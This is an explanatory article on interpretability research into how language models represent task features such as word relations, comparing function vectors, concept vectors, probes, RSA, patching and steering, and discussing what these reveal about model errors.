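# How language models represent abstract features of tasks, and what this explains about their failures

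## Background: task features, activation directions and how they are measured

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, changes those numbers step by step, and converts the result into a probability for every possible next word. Training sets these steps by adjusting billions of internal parameters, called weights, until the predictions improve. Because developers do not write the steps themselves, they do not know in advance what the intermediate numbers represent.

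Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the numbers inside a model that match features of its input. Some look for the things a text mentions, such as a city or a person. Others look for properties of the task that a prompt sets, such as whether it asks for an antonym or a category, whether an argument is valid, or which rule governs a puzzle. Finding a pattern that matches such a property could help explain a model's mistakes. For example, if a model stores "this argument is valid" and "this conclusion is true" as nearly the same pattern, it may call a bad argument valid because the conclusion is true.

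Most of this research uses open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run the model and record what happens inside it.

### What is inside a language model?

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last token into probabilities for the next token.

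The layers do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total at each token as the residual stream. For layer $\ell$ the sum is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers usually record it at the last token of the prompt, because the answer comes from there. They may record the whole residual stream or the output of a single head.

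The residual stream has hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 16 attention heads, or 448 in total. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total.

Researchers look for directions in this space, rather than for the meaning of individual coordinates, because no coordinate has a special standing. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream through a matrix multiplication and adds its output through another, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get exactly the same predictions. Elhage and colleagues call this having no "privileged basis".

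Neurons are different because each one applies its own non-linear function. For years researchers avoided them because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Two publications from late 2026 dispute that reasoning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and argues that the field misread its classic examples of neurons that mix unrelated concepts. Even if both are right, directions remain useful, because a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is itself a vector and a task feature may depend on many neurons and attention heads together.

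### What is a task feature?

The clearest setting in which to see a task feature is in-context learning, where a model does a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty", even though the word "antonym" never appears. The activations at the final arrow must differ from those at the end of "apple → fruit, hammer → tool, clean →", because otherwise the model would give both prompts the same answer.

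Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They ran GPT-J on many antonym prompts and averaged the activations at the last token. Then they gave the model a new word with no examples and added the average to the activation at layer 12. GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. That success rate is modest, but an average over many prompts contains little about any particular word and mostly reflects what the prompts have in common.

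A task feature is a property of a task that a person can name and label, such as the relation asked for, the question format or the hidden rule that applies. A content feature describes what the text is about. For example, a hotel review, a geography quiz and a request to translate a French menu from Montmartre can share the content feature "this text is about Paris", even though they involve different tasks. Texts on different topics can likewise share a task feature. The examples "hot → cold" and "big → small" have no topic in common, but both set the task of giving a word's opposite.

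One experiment pulls the two apart inside a single sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model's MLP layers, used it to find groups of features that seemed to matter, and then changed those features in the original model. Three things turned out to be separately adjustable:

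- the operation (replacing "antonym" features with "synonym" features made the model give a synonym, in the right language each time);
- the word operated on (replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot"); and
- the language of the answer.

The operation is a task feature, and the word operated on is content. The replacement features for both came from English prompts but worked in all three languages, which is good evidence that the model does not keep a separate antonym mechanism for each language. However, the synonym features needed about six times their natural strength to produce the effect shown. Lindsey and colleagues also report getting satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the result shows that such a separation can exist in one model, but not how common it is.

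### What does it mean to say that a feature is a direction?

A direction is a vector $v$ in activation space. How far an activation $h$ lies along it is the dot product $h \cdot v$ divided by the length of $v$. Researchers treat the result as the strength of the corresponding feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation for the Matterhorn, which would lie far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" at the same time.

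The claim that models work this way is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, set out and then criticise, it has two parts. Each feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and an activation is the sum of whichever features are present:

$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given prompt. The sum can contain far more features than the space has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment in which the number of storable features grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers are limited to linear operations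 when recovering them.

There are some reasons to expect models to represent features as directions. The residual stream is a running sum, so adding a vector is the natural way for a layer to pass information to later layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simplified mathematical model that the next-word objective and the usual training method together favour linear representations, and confirms some of its predictions in Llama 2. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that this theory covers only the last layer, whereas experiments keep finding the clearest directions in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained why the directions are clearest there.

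The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, which needs two dimensions. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circle to count forward through the week. The weak form claims only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute it, because a defender can always reply that the tested feature is not one of them. They want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and set of prompts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues that the name "linear representation hypothesis" covers a family of hypotheses that differ on when two representations count as the same.

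Small changes of definition can reverse a result. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers tried to read from its activations whether each square held a black or a white stone, and a linear method got 62–75% right. When they instead tried to read whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The information was already there in linear form, but under a different label from the one they first tried. Similarly, a failed search for a task feature's direction may only mean that the model divides up tasks differently from the person who wrote the labels.

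### How do researchers measure a task feature?

Researchers mostly use five tools, which have separate origins. Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to compare systems whose raw signals do not match up one to one, such as a brain and a computer model. Arithmetic on word vectors drew wide attention in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues reported that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Alain and Bengio wrote about linear probes in 2017. Activation patching adapts causal mediation analysis from statistics. Steering is the newest tool, and most of its literature dates from 2023 onwards. The vocabulary of directions spread quickly at about the same time. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

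All five start the same way. A researcher writes a set of prompts, labels each with a task feature, runs them through the model and records an activation $h_i$ for each prompt $i$.

The difference-in-means vector is the simplest to compute. It is the average activation for one class of prompts minus the average for the other:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

The prompts can be sorted by the correct answers or by the model's own answers, and the two can give different vectors if the model makes many mistakes. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses the model's own answers, to capture what the model itself treats as valid. Subtraction yields a vector even when the labels are random, so a difference-in-means vector counts as evidence only if it also proves useful on prompts that did not go into the averages.

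A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a label off activations. For a label with two values it usually takes the form

$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probe classifies its training prompts well. The vector $w$ need not point the same way as the difference in means, since the probe will exploit any combination of numbers that separates the classes. This flexibility carries a risk. If each activation has 4,000 numbers and there are only 1,000 prompts, a probe can normally fit any labels whatever, including random ones. Its accuracy means something only on prompts that it did not see in training.

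Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses no trained classifier. It tests whether prompts that share a label also have similar activations. For every pair of prompts one computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert h_j \rVert}$$

One then builds a second matrix $L$, with $L_{ij} = 1$ if prompts $i$ and $j$ have the same label and 0 if they do not. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the two, taking each pair of prompts once:

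$$\text{RSA} = \rho\,(S_{ij},\, L_{ij}) \quad \text{for } i > j$$

Spearman correlation replaces values with their ranks, gives tied values their average rank, and then computes an ordinary correlation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) scored each attention head separately in this way, on 1,050 prompts covering seven relations in three formats. The researcher needs to compute the similarities only once, and can then compare them with a label matrix for the relation and another for the question format.

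Activation patching intervenes in the computation. It replaces an activation in one run with one from another run, to see whether the output changes. Take the clean prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" and a corrupted version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", in which the examples no longer follow a rule. The researcher first records what a given attention head outputs on clean prompts and averages it, which gives $\bar{a}$. Next, the model runs on the corrupted prompt while the researcher overwrites that one head's output with $\bar{a}$. The causal indirect effect is the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

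$$\text{CIE} = P(y \mid \text{corrupted},\, a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

If the probability of "dirty" rises from 0.05 to 0.30, that head's effect is 0.25. Todd and colleagues repeated this for every head and averaged the effects over tasks and prompts. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. A concept vector is the same kind of sum, but over the heads that RSA selects.

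Steering also intervenes, by adding a vector to the activations during a run:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. The vector can come from any of the other tools. Bertolazzi and colleagues added or subtracted their vector at its original length. Opiełka and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best for each model, which is reasonable for comparing vectors but shows each vector under its most favourable conditions.

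*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The vectors worked on average, but they had little effect, or the wrong effect, on some behaviours and some individual questions. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired training examples pointed in roughly the same direction, and when the two classes separated cleanly along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A weak steering result could therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the feature or that the vector represents it poorly.

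### A worked example with four prompts

The tools can disagree about the same activations, and an example small enough to check by hand shows how. Imagine a model whose activations have just two numbers. One is the position along a relation axis, where antonym prompts are positive and category prompts negative. The other is the position along a format axis, where open-ended questions are positive and multiple-choice questions negative. The four prompts are:

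- antonym, open-ended: (2, 1)
- antonym, multiple-choice: (2, −1)
- category, open-ended: (−2, 1)
- category, multiple-choice: (−2, −1)

If we swap the lengths of the axes so that format makes the larger difference, the activations become (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each prompt is still on the same side of both axes. The cosine similarities for the six pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Same relation? | Cosine, relation axis longer | Cosine, format axis longer |
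|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | Yes | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Category open-ended, category multiple-choice | Yes | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Antonym open-ended, category open-ended | No | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category multiple-choice | No | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Antonym open-ended, category multiple-choice | No | −1 | −1 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category open-ended | No | −1 | −1 |

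When the relation axis is longer, the two same-relation pairs are the most similar. With ties averaged, their cosines rank 5.5, those of the −0.6 pairs rank 3.5 and those of the −1 pairs rank 1.5. In the label matrix, the two same-relation pairs rank 5.5 and the other four rank 2.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is $12/\sqrt{16 \times 12}$, about 0.87. It is below 1, even though both same-relation pairs have higher cosines than all the others, because the four different-relation pairs are tied in the label matrix but have two different cosines.

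When the format axis is longer, the same-relation pairs drop to the middle of the ranking, with half of the different-relation pairs above them and half below. The contributions from the two halves cancel, so RSA for relation is exactly 0. RSA for format rises from 0 before the swap to 0.87.

The swap halves the length of the difference-in-means vector but doesn't change its direction. Before the swap, the antonym average is (2, 0) and the category average is (−2, 0), so the vector is (4, 0). Afterwards the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the vector is (2, 0), which still points exactly along the relation axis. A linear probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$ classifies all four prompts correctly in both cases. A researcher who relied on RSA would report that the relation had vanished from the activations, even though the probe's accuracy is unchanged.

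Difference in means and probes would both have given the correct result, because they can pick out a feature that accounts for very little of the overall variation, whereas RSA is sensitive to how much the feature accounts for. But both methods can mix up two features when the prompts are unbalanced. Suppose that, with the format axis longer, every antonym prompt were open-ended and every category prompt multiple-choice. The difference in means would be (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which points more towards format than relation, and a probe could score perfectly by using the format alone. The correct result above depends on having prompts for each relation in each format.

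Real networks show the same effect. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both correctly on every new input. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. By RSA, the network looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature. In the underlying experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that computed the same kind of hard function could look less like each other than like a network computing simple ones.

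RSA is still worth using, because it sometimes does better than methods that fit weights. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compared RSA with regression on simulated data where the right answer was known. Regression did better when the responses were direct weighted sums of the features, and RSA with correlation distances did better under some other conditions. Removing the features' correlations and differences in scale made RSA less accurate but did not change the accuracy of regression. We would expect this from the four prompts, since regression can reweight the axes and RSA takes their lengths as given.

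### Three questions for every case

Because the tools measure different things, a claim that a model "represents" a task feature is too vague to test. It helps to break it into three questions:

1. Can the feature be read from the activations?
2. Is its representation invariant, that is, does it stay the same while wording, language or format changes and the task feature does not?
3. Does the model use it to produce its answer?

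A linear probe with good accuracy on new prompts shows that the feature can be read, but it does not establish invariance, even if the probe succeeds in every format. Suppose a model stored the relation on one axis for open-ended questions and on a perpendicular axis for multiple-choice ones, so that the antonym and category prompts sat at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in the open-ended format and at (0, 2) and (0, −2) in the multiple-choice format. A probe with $w = (1, 1)$ would give 2, −2, 2 and −2, and so classify all four correctly, even though the two formats store the relation in unrelated ways. To detect this, a researcher has to train the probe on one format and test it on the other, or compare the vectors from each format directly. A probe trained on the open-ended prompts, with $w = (1, 0)$, would give 0 for both multiple-choice prompts and could not tell them apart.

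A probe gives even less evidence about whether the model uses a representation, because the probe is not part of the model. It is a separate classifier that a researcher trains on copied activations, and the model's later layers might ignore the direction it finds. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which runs from the input to the activation, from its use, which runs from the activation to the output. To get evidence about use, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes. They can do this by patching, by steering, or by swapping a whole subspace that a training procedure has found.

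The result of an intervention is easier to interpret when the changed activation is close to those that ordinary prompts produce. In the four-prompt example with the longer format axis, adding (−2, 0) to the activation for the open-ended antonym prompt moves it from (1, 2) to (−1, 2), where the open-ended category prompt lies. If the model then names a category, that is strong evidence that it uses this direction. Adding (−20, 0) would move the activation far from any that ordinary prompts produce, and a changed answer would be much harder to interpret.

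A good result on one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the attention heads of four models by causal effect and by how well they grouped prompts by relation regardless of format. The top five heads in the two rankings did not overlap in any of the models. This difference matters most when a model gives a wrong answer, because a probe may still recover the correct relation or rule from the activations. That shows the information reached that layer, but not whether it stayed the same across formats or whether anything later in the model used it.

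## Word relations across question formats: function vectors and concept vectors

Word relations, such as a word's opposite, plural or French translation, are convenient for studying task features. Examples are plentiful, the answer is usually one word, and the same relation can appear in an open-ended question, a multiple-choice question or another language. In 2023 two groups independently found that a model condenses the examples in a prompt into a vector, which can make the model perform the task on a new word without any examples. Later studies examined whether the vector represents the relation itself or only the relation in one format. If a model stores "antonym" separately for each format, it might get the relation right in one format and wrong in another.

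### From examples to a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "apple → red, lime → green, plum →" and recorded the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They used "plum" as a dummy so that the recording would not depend on the word the model would later be tested on. They then ran the model on "corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation in the same layer with the recorded one, which they called a task vector. If the model now answers "yellow", the vector must have carried the task, because nothing else in the second prompt relates to colours.

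Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, inserting a task vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reach with examples in the prompt. Without the vector, they reached only 10–20% of that accuracy. A task vector could also override the examples. When a prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model performed the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time.

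Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry this information, using the activation patching described above. They kept only clean prompts that the model answers correctly and corrupted them by shuffling the answers among the examples. They then ranked the heads by average causal indirect effect and, for each task, added up the top heads' average outputs.

If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on clean prompts for task $t$, the function vector is

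$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Every task uses the same set of heads $\mathcal{A}$, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. The set contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120. In GPT-J, these heads draw mainly on the answers in the examples.

The last step is to add $v_t$ to the residual stream, about a third of the way through the layers, while the model reads a query word with no examples. On six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%. These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Choosing heads by their effect makes a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the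 average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at the same layer, accuracy on the six tasks reached only 9.5%.

A function vector triggers a computation in later layers rather than containing the answer itself, and it has little effect when added near the end of the model. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, confirmed this on a task with repetition rules. With no examples in the prompt, a function vector raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel switched off the later heads that retrieve the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that, across 12 tasks and six models, function vectors often produced the right answer even though the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into next-word probabilities, did not reveal that answer at any intermediate layer.

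A fixed vector is also limited because it adds the same shift for every query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says that how task vectors emerge and work is still poorly understood, and proposes that a task vector forms as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) replaces the vector with an operation that also rescales each head's output, so the effect of the examples can vary with the query.

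Todd and colleagues described function vectors as robust to changes of context, with good evidence. Across 20 other prompt templates with different prefixes and separators, adding the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym 52.7% of the time. But these open-ended prompts all require the model to produce the answer word itself, so the results don't show whether the vector would stay the same in a multiple-choice question.

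### Do instructions and examples produce the same vector?

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" sets the same task as a list of countries and capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from instructions to test whether a model represents the two alike. They had Llama 3.1 405B write instructions for about 50 of the tasks from the 2023 work and kept the five best instructions for each task. They couldn't shuffle an instruction the way they could shuffle examples, so they used three kinds of uninformative text instead: token strings that the model rates as about equally probable, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks.

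Instructions yielded working vectors, which in the best models raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50%. However, these vectors came mostly from different heads than the vectors from examples did. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Chance would give fewer than one. The effect of instructions was also more spread out, with each top head contributing less.

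Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, which weakens this evidence. In a more informative test, Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors from heads selected with one kind of prompt and activations from the other. Combining heads selected with instructions and activations from examples mostly worked better than the reverse combination. The researchers suggest that learning from examples is the more basic ability, since base models already have it, whereas following instructions takes further training.

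The models in this study have 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks are simple. Davidson and colleagues also point out that their method did not find a common representation, but that this does not prove none exists.

### Separate features for detecting and executing a task

A function vector is a sum that may contain several features. One way to separate them is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to something a person can recognise.

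Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to task vectors, mainly in Gemma 1 2B. Applying an autoencoder directly failed because a task vector is an average over many prompts and does not resemble the single activations on which the autoencoder was trained. The result contained more than ten directions, most of them irrelevant to the task. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights of the directions until the rebuilt vector made the model perform the task well, while penalising large weights. This removed about 70% of the directions and kept the vector's effect.

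The remaining features included "task-execution features", which are active just before the model has to carry out the task. In the phrase "hot and cold", the antonym feature is active on "and", before "cold" appears. In prompts with examples, about 90% of these features' activity falls on the arrows. Most of the features improved performance on one task when added alone, though related tasks, such as translations, shared some features.

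Kharlapenko and colleagues searched for other directions with a causal effect and found task-detection features. These are active when the text has just completed an instance of the task, and about 97% of their activity falls on the answers in the examples. They work best at layer 11, one layer before the execution features. When the researchers removed a task's detection feature, its execution feature usually became much less active. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

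This fits the earlier finding that the heads behind function vectors draw on the answers in the examples. The detection features are active on those same tokens, so the heads may be carrying the features' signal to the final arrow. However, this evidence comes from only one small model, and Kharlapenko and colleagues often found several competing detection and execution features for a single task.

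### Which heads represent a relation in every format?

Opiełka and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions directly. Their seven relations were antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. The open-ended prompts contained five examples and the multiple-choice prompts contained three. A multiple-choice prompt listed four words labelled (a) to (d), and the model had to give the letter of the correct word. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, all open-weight and released in 2024.

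They ranked every attention head in two ways. The function vector ranking used the causal indirect effect, averaged over all three formats rather than over open-ended English alone. The concept vector ranking used each head's RSA score for the relation, which does not depend on whether the head affects the answer. The table shows how many top-ranked heads the two rankings shared. In the last column, we calculated how many they would share by chance, which is 100 × 100 / 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B, with its 1,024 heads.

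| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The two rankings share no heads in the top five, but their top 100s overlap about three to seven times as much as expected by chance. The two kinds of head are also in similar layers.

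The vectors differ as the rankings suggest they would. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so they were nearly identical even when the relations differed. The average for concept vectors was 0.55, so they still carry some information about format, but much less. Function vectors for the same relation were almost perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice prompts to ask for the word instead of the letter, so the type of answer does not fully explain the difference.

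They conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", with no format-independent antonym direction inside it. The first claim is well supported, but the second does not follow from the cosines, because a large difference in format can hide a shared relation, as in the four-prompt example above. One could check for a shared relation by subtracting each format's average from the vectors before comparing them, or by testing a probe across formats.

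One of their own experiments suggests that some of the relation is shared across formats. Using Llama 3.1 70B, they recorded attention-head activations on clean prompts in one format and patched them into corrupted prompts in another. Patching a single head from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by up to 0.23 on average, so the multiple-choice vector contains something that helps the model answer open-ended questions. The effect of patching from open-ended English to multiple-choice prompts was at most 0.02. In all six combinations of source and target format, the five most effective heads included at least one standard function-vector head and no concept-vector heads.

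### Steering prompts that mix two tasks

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix examples of two tasks, always pairing English-to-French translation with another relation such as antonym. For example, a prompt might contain "indoor → outdoor" and "noise → bruit", followed by a new word. Without an added vector, the models tended to translate. The researchers tried to push them towards the other relation by adding a vector taken from separate prompts in one of the three formats.

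For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without steering gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French *salé*, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, from adding an antonym vector.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
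| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts conveyed the right relation but also switched the output to French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model write the bracket that comes before an answer letter instead of the antonym. With the concept vector, the model wrote "sweet" every time.

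The same pattern held on average over 100 prompts for each relation. Function vectors had the larger effect when they came from open-ended English prompts, which match the format of the test. Concept vectors had a smaller effect, but it was more consistent when the formats differed. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French words almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, so they seem to carry a general signal for "foreign language". In another version of the test, where the mixed prompts were in Spanish, a concept vector from English prompts made Llama 3.1 70B favour the Spanish antonym. The vector apparently strengthened the antonym task, while the prompt determined the language.

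The size of these effects calls for some caution. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, depending on the model, which may push activations well beyond what ordinary prompts produce. They also chose the strength and the number of heads using antonym prompts, so the "salty" example comes from the relation they used to tune the method. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used only Llama 3.1 models and built each concept vector from three heads. In that version, both function vectors and concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The result for French has therefore held up better than the one for multiple choice.

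### What does this explain about errors?

In the preprint, Opiełka and colleagues compared concept vectors from 168 open-ended questions that the model answered correctly with those from 132 that it got wrong. The vectors could represent the correct relation in both cases. They infer that the model detects the relation in its early-to-middle layers and that later layers may or may not use it.

The result rules out one explanation for these errors, that the model failed to recognise the relation, but it is weaker evidence about what did go wrong. An answer counted as correct only if its first token matched the listed answer. If the listed opposite of "hairy" is "hairless" and the model says "bald", that counts as an error, even though the answer is reasonable and uses the right relation. Opiełka and colleagues mention ambiguous answers and uncertainty about particular words as possible causes.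 To show that the model had the relation but failed to use it, they would need to separate answers that follow the wrong relation, such as a synonym of "hairy", from answers that follow the right one but use an unexpected word, and they do not report doing so.

When a prompt has very few examples, a model may fail because it has not recognised the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors from prompts with one example grouped mostly by format, and with two examples they began to group by relation. Accuracy and the RSA score rose together up to about five examples. This is only a correlation, since more examples could improve each separately. The pattern is also limited to verbal relations, because the preprint found no comparable representation of "next" or "previous".

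*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence that failing to recognise the task causes errors. The tasks had similar-looking inputs, so a model could tell them apart only by working out the rule. In six tasks, the model had to find the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun or the first verb. In six others, it had to apply an operation such as AND or XOR to binary numbers. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy was higher when the activations for different tasks were easier to tell apart. Fine-tuning the early layers improved both this separation and accuracy more than fine-tuning the late layers did. In a small transformer trained from scratch, overlapping tasks never separated fully, and Han and colleagues suspect that language models confuse related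 tasks for the same reason.

A model can therefore make a mistake because it has not identified the task, or because it has identified the task but fails to find the right word. The studies of word relations show less about why a model handles a relation in one format but not in another, though they seem well suited to explain it. In the preprint, the Llama models answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, although their function vectors for those questions had little in common with those for open-ended questions. Separate representations for each format evidently do no harm when the model has a good one for each. They might do harm in an unfamiliar format, but neither version of the study tested one.

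### Detection and execution, or a backup circuit?

Concept vectors represent the relation consistently, so it is odd that they have almost no effect when the prompt contains no examples. In the preprint, function vectors brought Llama 3.1 8B to about 50% accuracy on such prompts, and concept vectors brought it to 14%. For the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 2%. Concept vectors can strengthen a task that the prompt already contains, as in the mixed prompts, but they cannot introduce one on their own.

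Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the relation and function-vector heads execute it. This fits Han and colleagues' description of in-context learning as encoding a task and then decoding it, and it fits the separate features found with sparse autoencoders. Their other hypothesis is that the concept-vector heads form a backup circuit, which runs in parallel and plays little part in normal operation. Models often contain such redundancy, and other components can partly take over when one is disabled. Two findings support this hypothesis. The two sets of heads lie in similar layers, whereas we would expect the concept-vector heads to come first if they detected the relation for the others to execute. Patching the concept-vector heads also had no notable effect.

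The patching result is weaker evidence for the backup hypothesis than it may seem. Patching tests whether a head can restore the answer in a corrupted prompt, where the examples follow no rule. A head that only strengthens an existing task representation would have nothing to strengthen there, so it would score near zero even if it mattered a lot in ordinary prompts. A better test would be to switch off the concept-vector heads in clean prompts and check whether the function-vector heads' output changes and whether the answers get worse.

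In a similar experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed detection features and saw execution features weaken. This does not confirm the detection hypothesis, because their detection features are active on the answers within the examples, while Opiełka and colleagues recorded concept vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the execution features are active. Detection features and concept vectors may be parts of one mechanism, but nobody has shown that they are the same representation.

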